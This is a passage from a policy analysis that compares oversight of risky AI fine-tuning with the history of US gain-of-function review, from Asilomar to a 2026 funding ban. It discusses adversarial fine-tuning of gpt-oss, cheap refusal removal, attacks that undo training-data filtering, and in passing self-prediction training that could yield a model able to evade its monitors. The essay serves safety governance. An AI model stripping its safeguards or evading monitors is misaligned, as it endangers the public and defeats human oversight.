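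OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, and the company released the weights in August 2025. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their datasets were small, their tools were simple and they did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. A patient adversary might draw more out of the model. The comparison with other open models probably overstates gpt-oss's small lead in dangerous capabilities, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models and mostly tested them without a web browser.

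### What the outside reviewers could change

Before publishing, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio; METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI can exploit software flaws. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

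OpenAI improved the test by following some of this advice. It added training data on laboratory errors and a new test built from procedures that had never been online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It turned down three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected it to add little. The second was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures because it reflects real work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a large gap. The third concerned how to combine open and closed models' answers when one of the models refuses.

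The reviewers advised OpenAI on how to measure the danger, but OpenAI did not ask them whether it should release the model. OpenAI also chose the reviewers, decided which advice to follow and had an interest in the outcome. Still, outsiders were able to criticise the experiment while there was time to change it, and none of the self-prediction papers describes a comparable review.

OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights private, withholding less than it had with GPT-2 in 2019. The paper describes the training only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues considered whether even this description would help an adversary, and judged that openness about the test mattered more. Their judgment is convincing for the removal of refusals, since many people had already published ways to do it, and for cybersecurity, where there was hardly any improvement to copy.

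### When every step is small

DeepSeek R1 was the main open model for comparison when the testing began. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Two other companies then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and once OpenAI added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out. Their release made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

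This argument is sound for a single release. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, withholding a model of similar ability protects almost nobody. But once the new model is released, it becomes part of the baseline that the next one is compared against.

Suppose a score of 100 means an open model is unacceptably dangerous, and the best open model scores 60. A rule allows any release that raises the best score by no more than 4 points. If each release raises it by the full 4 points, the tenth reaches 100, so a model can comply with the rule and still be unacceptably dangerous. In general, it takes (D − C)/s releases to get from the current best score C to the danger level D, where s is the largest permitted step. Halving the step to 2 points only doubles the number of releases to 20, which isn't much of a delay when several companies release models every year.

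Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some tests in OpenAI's study had margins of error several points wide, so a reviewer might not be able to tell a 4-point step from no step.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a high level of risk without any clear jump, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's question about High capability addresses absolute risk, because a fixed limit at 100 would stop the tenth release however small the step from the ninth. But the limit binds only companies that adopt it. Once a competitor has released a model at 100, under the marginal argument releasing another would seem to do no further harm.

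Reviewers could instead measure every increase from a fixed starting point. With a total allowance of 20 points above the original 60, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail. This seems unfair to the sixth developer, who has added no more than the others, and it achieves little while the first five models remain available. But it does stop the total from rising further, which the rule on single steps never does. Reviewers should therefore use the fixed limit to decide whether a release goes ahead, and the comparison between models to decide which releases need the closest examination.

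The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning methods. A reviewer who compares each new paper on self-prediction only with the previous one would probably approve them all, including the one that finally produces a model able to evade its monitors.

### A 2023 experiment without a control group

Two years earlier, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had tried to measure the danger by watching people use a fine-tuned model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, they used two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model. One had the safeguards that Meta had trained into it, and the other had been fine-tuned by developers to answer anything, for about $200. The researchers spent another $20 on LoRA training with virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. They estimated that renting the computing power for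 the original training would have cost between $3 million and $6 million.

Seventeen participants, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played a bioterrorist who openly sought the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread. Each participant questioned both versions for one to three hours and could also search the web.

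The version with safeguards almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed to acquire the virus, though one came very close. The researchers could get all of it from the altered model in under an hour, but they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore. They left the detailed conversations out of the paper and offered to consider requests for more of them case by case. From these results they concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents. They proposed that developers be liable for resulting catastrophes and be required to insure against them.

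The study had no group that used the internet without a language model, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed to the participants' progress. In *Propaganda or Science*, an anonymous blogger made a similar complaint about the wider literature after checking the sources on biological risk in a policy paper about open models. The blogger found that, apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, the only evidence was a single experiment without a control group.

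Gopal and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They claimed only that the model made information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere, and they argued that ease affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but measuring how much easier the model makes it requires a control group. One of the researchers later agreed that a web-search group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The researcher still expected more capable open models to do so.

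In *Public Weights?* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of some of the researchers at SecureBio, wrote that he liked much of the paper but thought it was unclear which danger it demonstrated. The experiment is good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply, but much weaker evidence that a model without safeguards brings anyone closer to a weapon.

Even someone with complete instructions would still have to do the laboratory work. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggested in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that a tool fine-tuned for biology could be riskier than a general chatbot, but that the physical work would still be very difficult.

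### Two trials with control groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of that physical part. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a working laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%).

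The models may still have helped a little. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

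The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the central tasks, because so few people finished them. If models had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the group with models would be expected to finish, compared with about five without them. Chance alone can easily produce such a gap, and the researchers calculate that their trial had only a 36% probability of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

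A second trial, done entirely on computers, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training did the longer coding tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models.

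Novices using models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, but the models often did even better alone. On the one test where models did not help, the researchers had given the key scientific paper to participants with and without models at the start. They suspect that this removed most of the advantage, though they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, how much a model helps depends heavily on the user's other resources, so the choice of control group matters.

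These trials also affect how to read OpenAI's result, because its definition of High depends on how much a model helps novices, but the test measured only what the model could do by itself. In one trial, novices got less out of the models than the models could achieve alone. In the other, models that do very well on written tests made little difference to laboratory work. A low test score is therefore stronger evidence against High capability than a high score is for it. But both trials used models from 2025, and neither tested a model that an adversary had fine-tuned. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

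Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. These were mostly closed models, so attackers could already get part of what they might want from an open model, and the marginal risk of an open release was smaller than it would be if those safeguards worked. But the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards later, which would increase the marginal risk of the open release.

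### Making open models resist retraining

If developers could build open models that resist harmful fine-tuning, there would be less need to review what other people do with them. Earlier methods tried to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model had learned it, but attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning that knowledge at all. They removed training documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering removed about 8% of the documents and caused no measurable loss of other abilities.

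The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models still knew far less about the subject than an unfiltered one. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which comes to $170 at $5 per GPU-hour. Anyone who can pay for that can probably pay for several times more. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The data for their attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and was only a fairly harmless substitute for the information an attacker would want.

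Filtering also did not stop models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. A search tool would supply such information, and web browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's test. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this use, but combining fine-tuning with information in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tried.

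OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Half the text may still be enough for a large model to learn the subject, which would explain why gpt-oss was the exception among the filtering studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

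O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. Self-prediction doesn't depend on any such set of documents. An attacker who wants to restore missing biology knowledge has to find or buy the data, but Park and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, got their training signal from the model's own answers. Filtering can't remove data that the model produces itself, so it offers little protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

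## Bird flu, horsepox and US dual-use review, 1975 to 2025

Developers can't yet make an open model that resists this kind of fine-tuning, so controlling the fine-tuning requires influencing the people who run the experiments. American biologists have fifty years of experience with this kind of control. They first tried to prevent accidents, and only later addressed the risk that someone would misuse published results. Most of their rules were attached to government grants, so the rules had much less force over research the government didn't fund.

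### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of these experiments. Researchers voluntarily observed the pause, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts, although the technique had harmed nobody. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to resume.

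They decided that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* they described four levels:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
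| Low | Makes a new combination that is unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | Might produce an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened organisms |
| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

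The participants trusted biological barriers most, meaning bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They put off a few experiments, including work with the genes of highly dangerous pathogens. They knew their risk estimates were partly guesswork, so they wanted strict rules at the start and regular revision as knowledge improved.

In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published guidelines requiring every institution it funded to set up a biosafety committee to oversee recombinant DNA experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. Before work starts, the committee checks that the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training suit the organism. Its task is to keep the organism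 inside the laboratory. Originally, it did not have to consider whether a published result could help an attacker.

The guidelines bind any institution that takes NIH money. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out that private companies have followed them voluntarily. They call Asilomar a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops, and they think the original fears were greatly overstated. NIH came to a similar view and relaxed the rules. It exempted some types of experiment, cut duplicate reviews and left more decisions to local institutions, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes.

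If the fears were overstated, nobody can say how many accidents the committees prevented, and there may have been none to prevent. The better reason to call Asilomar a success is that the research continued under precautions, which officials loosened when the evidence allowed. Some critics still regard Asilomar as alarmism. Others object that scientists wrote their own rules to avoid outside regulation. If that was their aim, it only partly worked, because towns, states and Congress spent about five years arguing over bills to restrict the research.

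AI researchers could easily copy the idea of matching precautions to risk and revising them as they learn. Biological containment is harder to copy because it relies on weakened bacteria that die if they escape, whereas a leaked LoRA adapter works on any copy of the original model. The nearest substitute is to run the experiment on a model too weak to be useful to anyone else, but the result may not hold for stronger models.

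### The bird-flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about half of those with confirmed infections have died. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between mammals. Two teams tested this in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined part of H5N1 with the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands passed a modified H5N1 from ferret to ferret so that it could adapt. Both teams produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

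NIH paid for both projects, apparently after judging them well designed, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. No federal policy yet required a review of how someone might misuse the results. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher, told Undark that health agencies had discussed the work heavily at the highest levels, so officials may well have considered the danger. But no rule required them to compare the experiments with safer ones or to agree in advance on what the teams would publish.

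NIH had the most control at this point. It could have refused to fund the experiments, or funded them only if they used a weakened virus. Once the experiments succeeded, the viruses existed and the teams knew how to make them again.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that the government had set up in 2004, became involved only after the teams had written their papers. In late 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions without the exact mutations. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, says the decision was unanimous. But the board could only advise, and some of the information was already public. Fouchier had told *Science* magazine that his team had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", so any virologist who read that knew the experiment could work. Cutting the mutations would still have helped by making the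 experiment slower to copy.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. The pause gave governments time to discuss the rules and prevented follow-up work by the researchers who took part, but it didn't affect the two finished papers or anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. A majority now thought publication would advance science and help protect public health. Relman was among those who still thought the risk too high. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the work, said the benefit of full publication "far outweighs the potential risks". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's about a month later.

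The one advantage of late review was that the board could look at real results. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, so it was less deadly than people had first feared, which nobody could have known from the grant application. But by then the board could do little except ask for cuts, and in the end it didn't insist on any. Relman has since argued that with pathogens of this kind, reviewers should ask at the outset whether anyone ought to do the experiment.

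### Lists of agents and experiments

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in 2012, and extended it to universities and other institutions in 2014. The policy covered only projects that involved both one of seven types of experiment and one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021, *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*). The experiments included making a pathogen spread more easily, and the pathogens included highly pathogenic bird flu. Researchers had to report such projects, their institutions had to assess the risk and write a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency had to approve the plan.

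A researcher can check a list like this in minutes, and most will find that their work isn't on it. But unlisted organisms can also produce dangerous results. In the early 2000s, two Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice, and accidentally made the virus more lethal. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so it wouldn't be an obvious choice for a list of human threats, but the result suggested that somebody might make smallpox more lethal in the same way.

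Lists are also slow to change. The US government keeps a separate list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register and accept inspections. Officials left the virus that causes COVID-19 off this list because every laboratory that tested patients would have had to report each positive sample. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that officials had to choose between hindering the pandemic response and leaving some risky research without this oversight.

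For reasons like these, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) recommends judging AI models by what they can do instead of by particular pathogens. The paper warns that a list of pathogens can create a false sense of security. The advice also applies to fine-tuning, because a list of dangerous abilities would stay current longer than a list of restricted models, which would be out of date within months. But reviewers would have to measure those abilities, which is much harder than looking up a model's name.

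### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to live anthrax, the agency discovered that it had shipped samples contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. These incidents showed that even leading government laboratories make serious mistakes, though none involved gain-of-function research. That autumn, the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. GAO reports that NIH identified 21 affected projects.

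The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a new framework. It applied to proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that somebody had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to spread widely among people and cause severe disease. Review took four steps:

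1. Scientists judged the quality of the proposal in the usual way.
2. The funding agency decided whether the proposal met the definition.
3. If so, a group of officials from across the department weighed its risks and benefits. Among other things, they asked whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.
4. The group advised the agency, which made the final decision.

The group reviewed only four projects before the framework ended. ASPR, the office that coordinated the process, describes the outcomes in *Research Reviews*. The group accepted two flu projects left over from the 2014 pause, both with changes, and NIH released the money in 2019. The third and fourth projects reached the group in 2019 and 2024, and it found the enhanced-pathogen parts of both unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the third project and none of the fourth.

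GAO's audit gives a different account of the third project, in which the group found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards and NIH then funded a revised version that avoided enhanced pathogens. The risky part did not go ahead in either account. But the two accounts differ on whether the reviewers turned the proposal down, so this basic fact is uncertain for one of only four cases.

Four is a small number compared with NIH's other work on the agents on the dual-use list. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving those agents between late 2017 and mid-2024. Most of those projects would not have tried to create a pandemic pathogen, so the low count could mean that such experiments are rare, and it doesn't prove that agencies were hiding work from the reviewers.

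But outsiders couldn't check this. The department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that it could mean anything from more likely than not to certain. The reviewers saw only what the funding agencies chose to send them. The department also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, partly because staff had received threats, so GAO couldn't judge whether they had the right expertise.

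One important project that never reached the group was run by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation that had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials said that the 2017 framework didn't apply because the viruses had not been shown to infect people. The same research had also been exempt from the 2014 pause, for which Baric gave almost the opposite reason. He said the virus was already adapted to human cells, so making it spread better would not count as a new function. Since either reason could exempt a virus, the definition left a lot to the judgement of whoever applied it.

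When EcoHealth reported in its second year that it had built hybrid viruses, NIH required it to stop work on any that grew much faster than the originals. A similar condition could be useful in AI research because reviewers wouldn't have to predict an experiment's result. Researchers could agree to stop and report if a trained model scores above a set limit on a test of a dangerous ability. This would depend on the researchers running the test and reporting what they find.

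### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

In January 2023 the biosecurity board concluded that the 2017 definition was too narrow. It wanted reviewers to consider pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or less deadly, as the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported. In May 2024 the White House science office published a new policy that combined the dual-use rules with the rules on pandemic pathogens. Its strictest category covered any experiment that could create a significant pandemic threat, whatever the starting pathogen. The office also recommended oversight of computer models that could help design dangerous agents, as Pannu and colleagues note.

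The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the science office to write stricter rules for dangerous gain-of-function research and to suspend federal funding in the meantime. NIH suspended its funding of such projects in June. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the new rules didn't arrive until July 2026.

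Scientists and officials spent years designing a policy that a new administration abandoned almost as soon as it began. The New Atlantis partly blames the virologists, who had treated the subject as a technical matter for specialists. When the pandemic made it political, few people outside the field trusted them to settle it. AI developers who want to review their own experiments could face the same distrust after a serious accident.

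### Horsepox

Kawaoka and Fouchier needed large grants and high-security laboratories, which gave officials several chances to intervene. The synthesis of the horsepox virus is a closer parallel to a small fine-tuning run. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada, led by the virologist David Evans, rebuilt the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The work cost roughly $100,000 and was paid for by Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a vaccine. The experiment was legal, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

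Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people. But it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and critics feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. The team replied that scientists already knew such a synthesis was possible, and that a better vaccine would be valuable. The first argument, that the paper added little risk, is only partly convincing, because knowing that something should work in principle is different from having a published example.

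None of the American rules would have required a review of the experiment, even if the team had done it in the United States. The 2017 framework covered only applications for the health department's own funding, and horsepox was not among the 15 agents on the dual-use list. Canada's rules are broader, and Musunuri and colleagues note that every Canadian institution working with pathogens must assess dual-use risks, whoever funds the work. The experiment still went ahead, so broader coverage doesn't guarantee a stricter decision.

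*PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use research reviewed the paper and approved it. By then the team had finished the experiment, and news reports had described it months earlier. The committee could still have asked for cuts to the methods, but, much like the biosecurity board with H5N1, it reviewed the work too late to prevent the experiment.

Journals rarely refuse such papers. Editors and their advisers also approved the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and a later experiment on another bird flu. Musunuri and colleagues found two exceptions. In 2014 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* withheld key gene sequences for a new botulinum toxin after its editors and the researchers had consulted government agencies. Another journal had rejected papers on smallpox and anthrax. Only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy on dual-use risks, and a researcher can bypass these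 policies by posting the paper online as a preprint before any journal reviews it. Preprints are routine in AI, so a journal or conference would usually review a paper too late to keep its contents from becoming public.

The two cases differ in cost, since $100,000 would pay for the self-knowledge run on Qwen2.5 1.5B more than 6,000 times. They also differ in how easily a supplier can spot a dangerous purchase. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse a suspicious one, but a company that rents out graphics processors can't easily tell a harmful fine-tuning run from a harmless one.

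### What virologists and their critics say

Virologists have a serious case for these experiments. Viruses mutate whether or not anybody studies them, and H5N1 has spread to dairy cattle and infected dozens of American farm workers. The World Health Organization counted 939 human cases between 2003 and November 2024, nearly half of them fatal. If scientists know which changes would let the virus spread through the air, health agencies can look for those changes and prepare vaccines before an outbreak. Both ferret experiments pointed to changes in the same protein, and Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that health agencies already give new strains with such changes priority for vaccine development.

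They also argue that broad rules would restrict a lot of useful work. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) found about 7,000 papers since 2000 in which researchers had strengthened or weakened a pathogen, often doing both in one study. About a quarter of the papers related to vaccine development. Researchers can't always predict which way a change will go, so a rule against strengthening pathogens would also discourage work that weakens them. About a fifth of the studies let the pathogen adapt over several generations, which requires no gene-editing equipment that a regulator could control.

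Critics reply that the people who bear the risk of a pandemic have not consented to it, as volunteers in a drug trial do, and that the whole population cannot be asked. In 2015 Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson proposed applying a rule from human-subjects research, under which an experiment must offer benefits that no other method can provide. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubts that the ferret experiments met this standard. Viruses in the wild face different pressures and may evolve differently, and he says the work produced nothing anyone could use to develop treatments or vaccines against H5N1. The published papers will also remain available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

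Part of the disagreement is about numbers that nobody knows. Suppose an accident could start a pandemic that kills ten million people. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the expected number of deaths is ten, and a modest improvement in vaccines could justify the work. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected number is 10,000, and only an enormous benefit could justify the work. When Lipsitch presented estimates of this kind in 2015, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." His doubts about the estimates were reasonable, but anyone who approves or rejects a project is guessing at the risk, even if they don't write the guess down.

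The evidence on the benefits and risks of this research is inconclusive. When GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts, seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak definitely caused by such research. One expert was convinced that it had caused COVID-19, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. Ordinary laboratory accidents are much better documented. Undark cites a count of more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections in the first two decades of this century, eight of them fatal.

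The case for the ferret experiments is therefore reasonable but modest. They seem to have helped health agencies decide which strains to watch, though it is hard to show that this has prevented any illness. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for safer alternatives first. Michael Imperiale, who defends gain-of-function research in general, told Undark that scientists should ask whether they really need to do such an experiment, and that most of the time the answer seems to be no.

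The self-prediction studies would do fairly well on that test, because only training can show how far the ability improves. A project that trained a model to deceive its monitors would need a stronger justification, because researchers might be able to test the monitors on a weaker model or a simpler task instead.

### What review cost

Sutton's own work shows how a refusal can leave a research question unanswered. Between 2013 and 2017, another bird flu, H7N9, infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600. Sutton had noticed new mutations when the virus spread between ferrets, and in 2018 he proposed putting them into H7N9 to see whether they made it more transmissible. After a three-year review, NIH refused and allowed him to work only with a weakened strain. He found mutations that changed the virus in laboratory dishes, but he still doesn't know whether they would help it spread.

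If those mutations appear in a future outbreak, health agencies may wish they had the result of the refused experiment. But human cases of H7N9 faded after China vaccinated its chickens, and the vaccination didn't depend on that experiment. The refusal may have been right, but three years was a long time to wait for it. Sutton says he no longer plans to do gain-of-function research.

Shorter delays affect more people. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues who study flu or coronaviruses had stopped work for up to six months while reviewers assessed the risk. This is especially hard on graduate students, who have only a few years to finish their research. Baric worries that stricter American rules will move the work to countries with weaker ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviews delay research or push it abroad. Most accounts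 of these problems come from the scientists affected, so they are useful but not impartial.

A six-month delay would be far more damaging in AI. The self-knowledge run on Qwen2.5 1.5B took less than four hours, less than a thousandth of that time. Developers might release several better open models before reviewers decided about the first. Researchers could also skip the review, which is much harder to do with a live virus in a university laboratory. They would have little reason to request a review for most small fine-tuning runs unless they could get an answer within days.

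## The US policy on high-risk life-sciences research, July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for a class of dangerous experiments, whereas earlier rules mostly required reviews. The White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. It covers everyone who receives or applies for federal life-sciences money, whichever organism they study, and relies heavily on researchers to identify their own risky projects. A review system for small AI experiments would probably have to do the same, because nobody else knows about those experiments in advance.

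### What the ban covers

The policy calls the banned class dangerous gain-of-function research, or DGOF. A project belongs to this class if it meets two conditions. It must involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
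2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
3. helping the agent resist useful treatments or avoid detection
4. making the agent more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The project must also risk "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that stops farm exports. Making a yeast resistant to one drug, for example, achieves the third outcome, but the project might still be acceptable if the yeast can't spread and other drugs kill it.

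*Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) traces the seven outcomes to the 2012 rules, which applied them to only 15 pathogens and toxins. The outcomes now apply to any microorganism that can harm people, animals or plants, so the mousepox experiment could qualify today.

The condition about societal consequences is harder to apply. It includes information hazards, so the harm could come from a published method as well as an escaped organism. A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, but gives no method for doing so.

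A project that might achieve one of the outcomes, but without a substantial risk of doing so, counts as "potential DGOF", and an agency can fund it after a federal board has reviewed it. Whether a project is banned or reviewed therefore depends on the word "substantial", which the policy doesn't define. If experts think an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus spread more easily, a reviewer who draws the line at 5% would ban it, while one who draws it at 25% would send it to the board. The policy does define "the potential" for an outcome as experts expecting it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

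The policy also bans federal funding for any life-sciences research in countries that the government considers a security concern. If China is one of them, the ban would cover grants like EcoHealth Alliance's, which passed money to a laboratory in Wuhan.

### From application to annual check

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants federal money to study which genes help a mild respiratory virus infect lung cells. She would go through these steps:

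1. Before applying, she decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF, and attests to her answer in writing.
2. If it may be either, she and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. This committee has at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no stake in it.
3. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.
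4. The funding agency checks her attestation. If it is considering funding a potential DGOF project, she and the committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
5. A single federal board, which serves every agency, reads these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
6. If the agency funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

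Researchers write the full assessment only after the agency has shown interest, so they don't have to write one for every unsuccessful application. Most applicants should only need to attest that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, but they still have to consider the question each time they apply.

The board has a narrower task than the group that reviewed projects under the 2017 framework. That group could accept a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risk. The new board must make sure that a project is not DGOF, and the researcher's plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming DGOF. Agency heads can ask for a faster, 30-day review when the work is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security and its benefits exceed its risks. The policy doesn't make clear whether research that would otherwise be banned could be approved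 through such a review.

Several features of the board address criticisms that GAO made of the old system. The government must publish the names of the board's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the board must report its recommendations every year. Its members will include specialists in security, ethics and law enforcement as well as biologists. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be marking their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. His claim is mostly fair, although the agencies set up the board and still make the final funding decision.

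The board's 90-day target would be a great improvement on the three years Troy Sutton waited for an answer about H7N9. But the policy sets no time limit for the university committee or the funding agency, and either could take longer than the board.

### Surprises, audits and penalties

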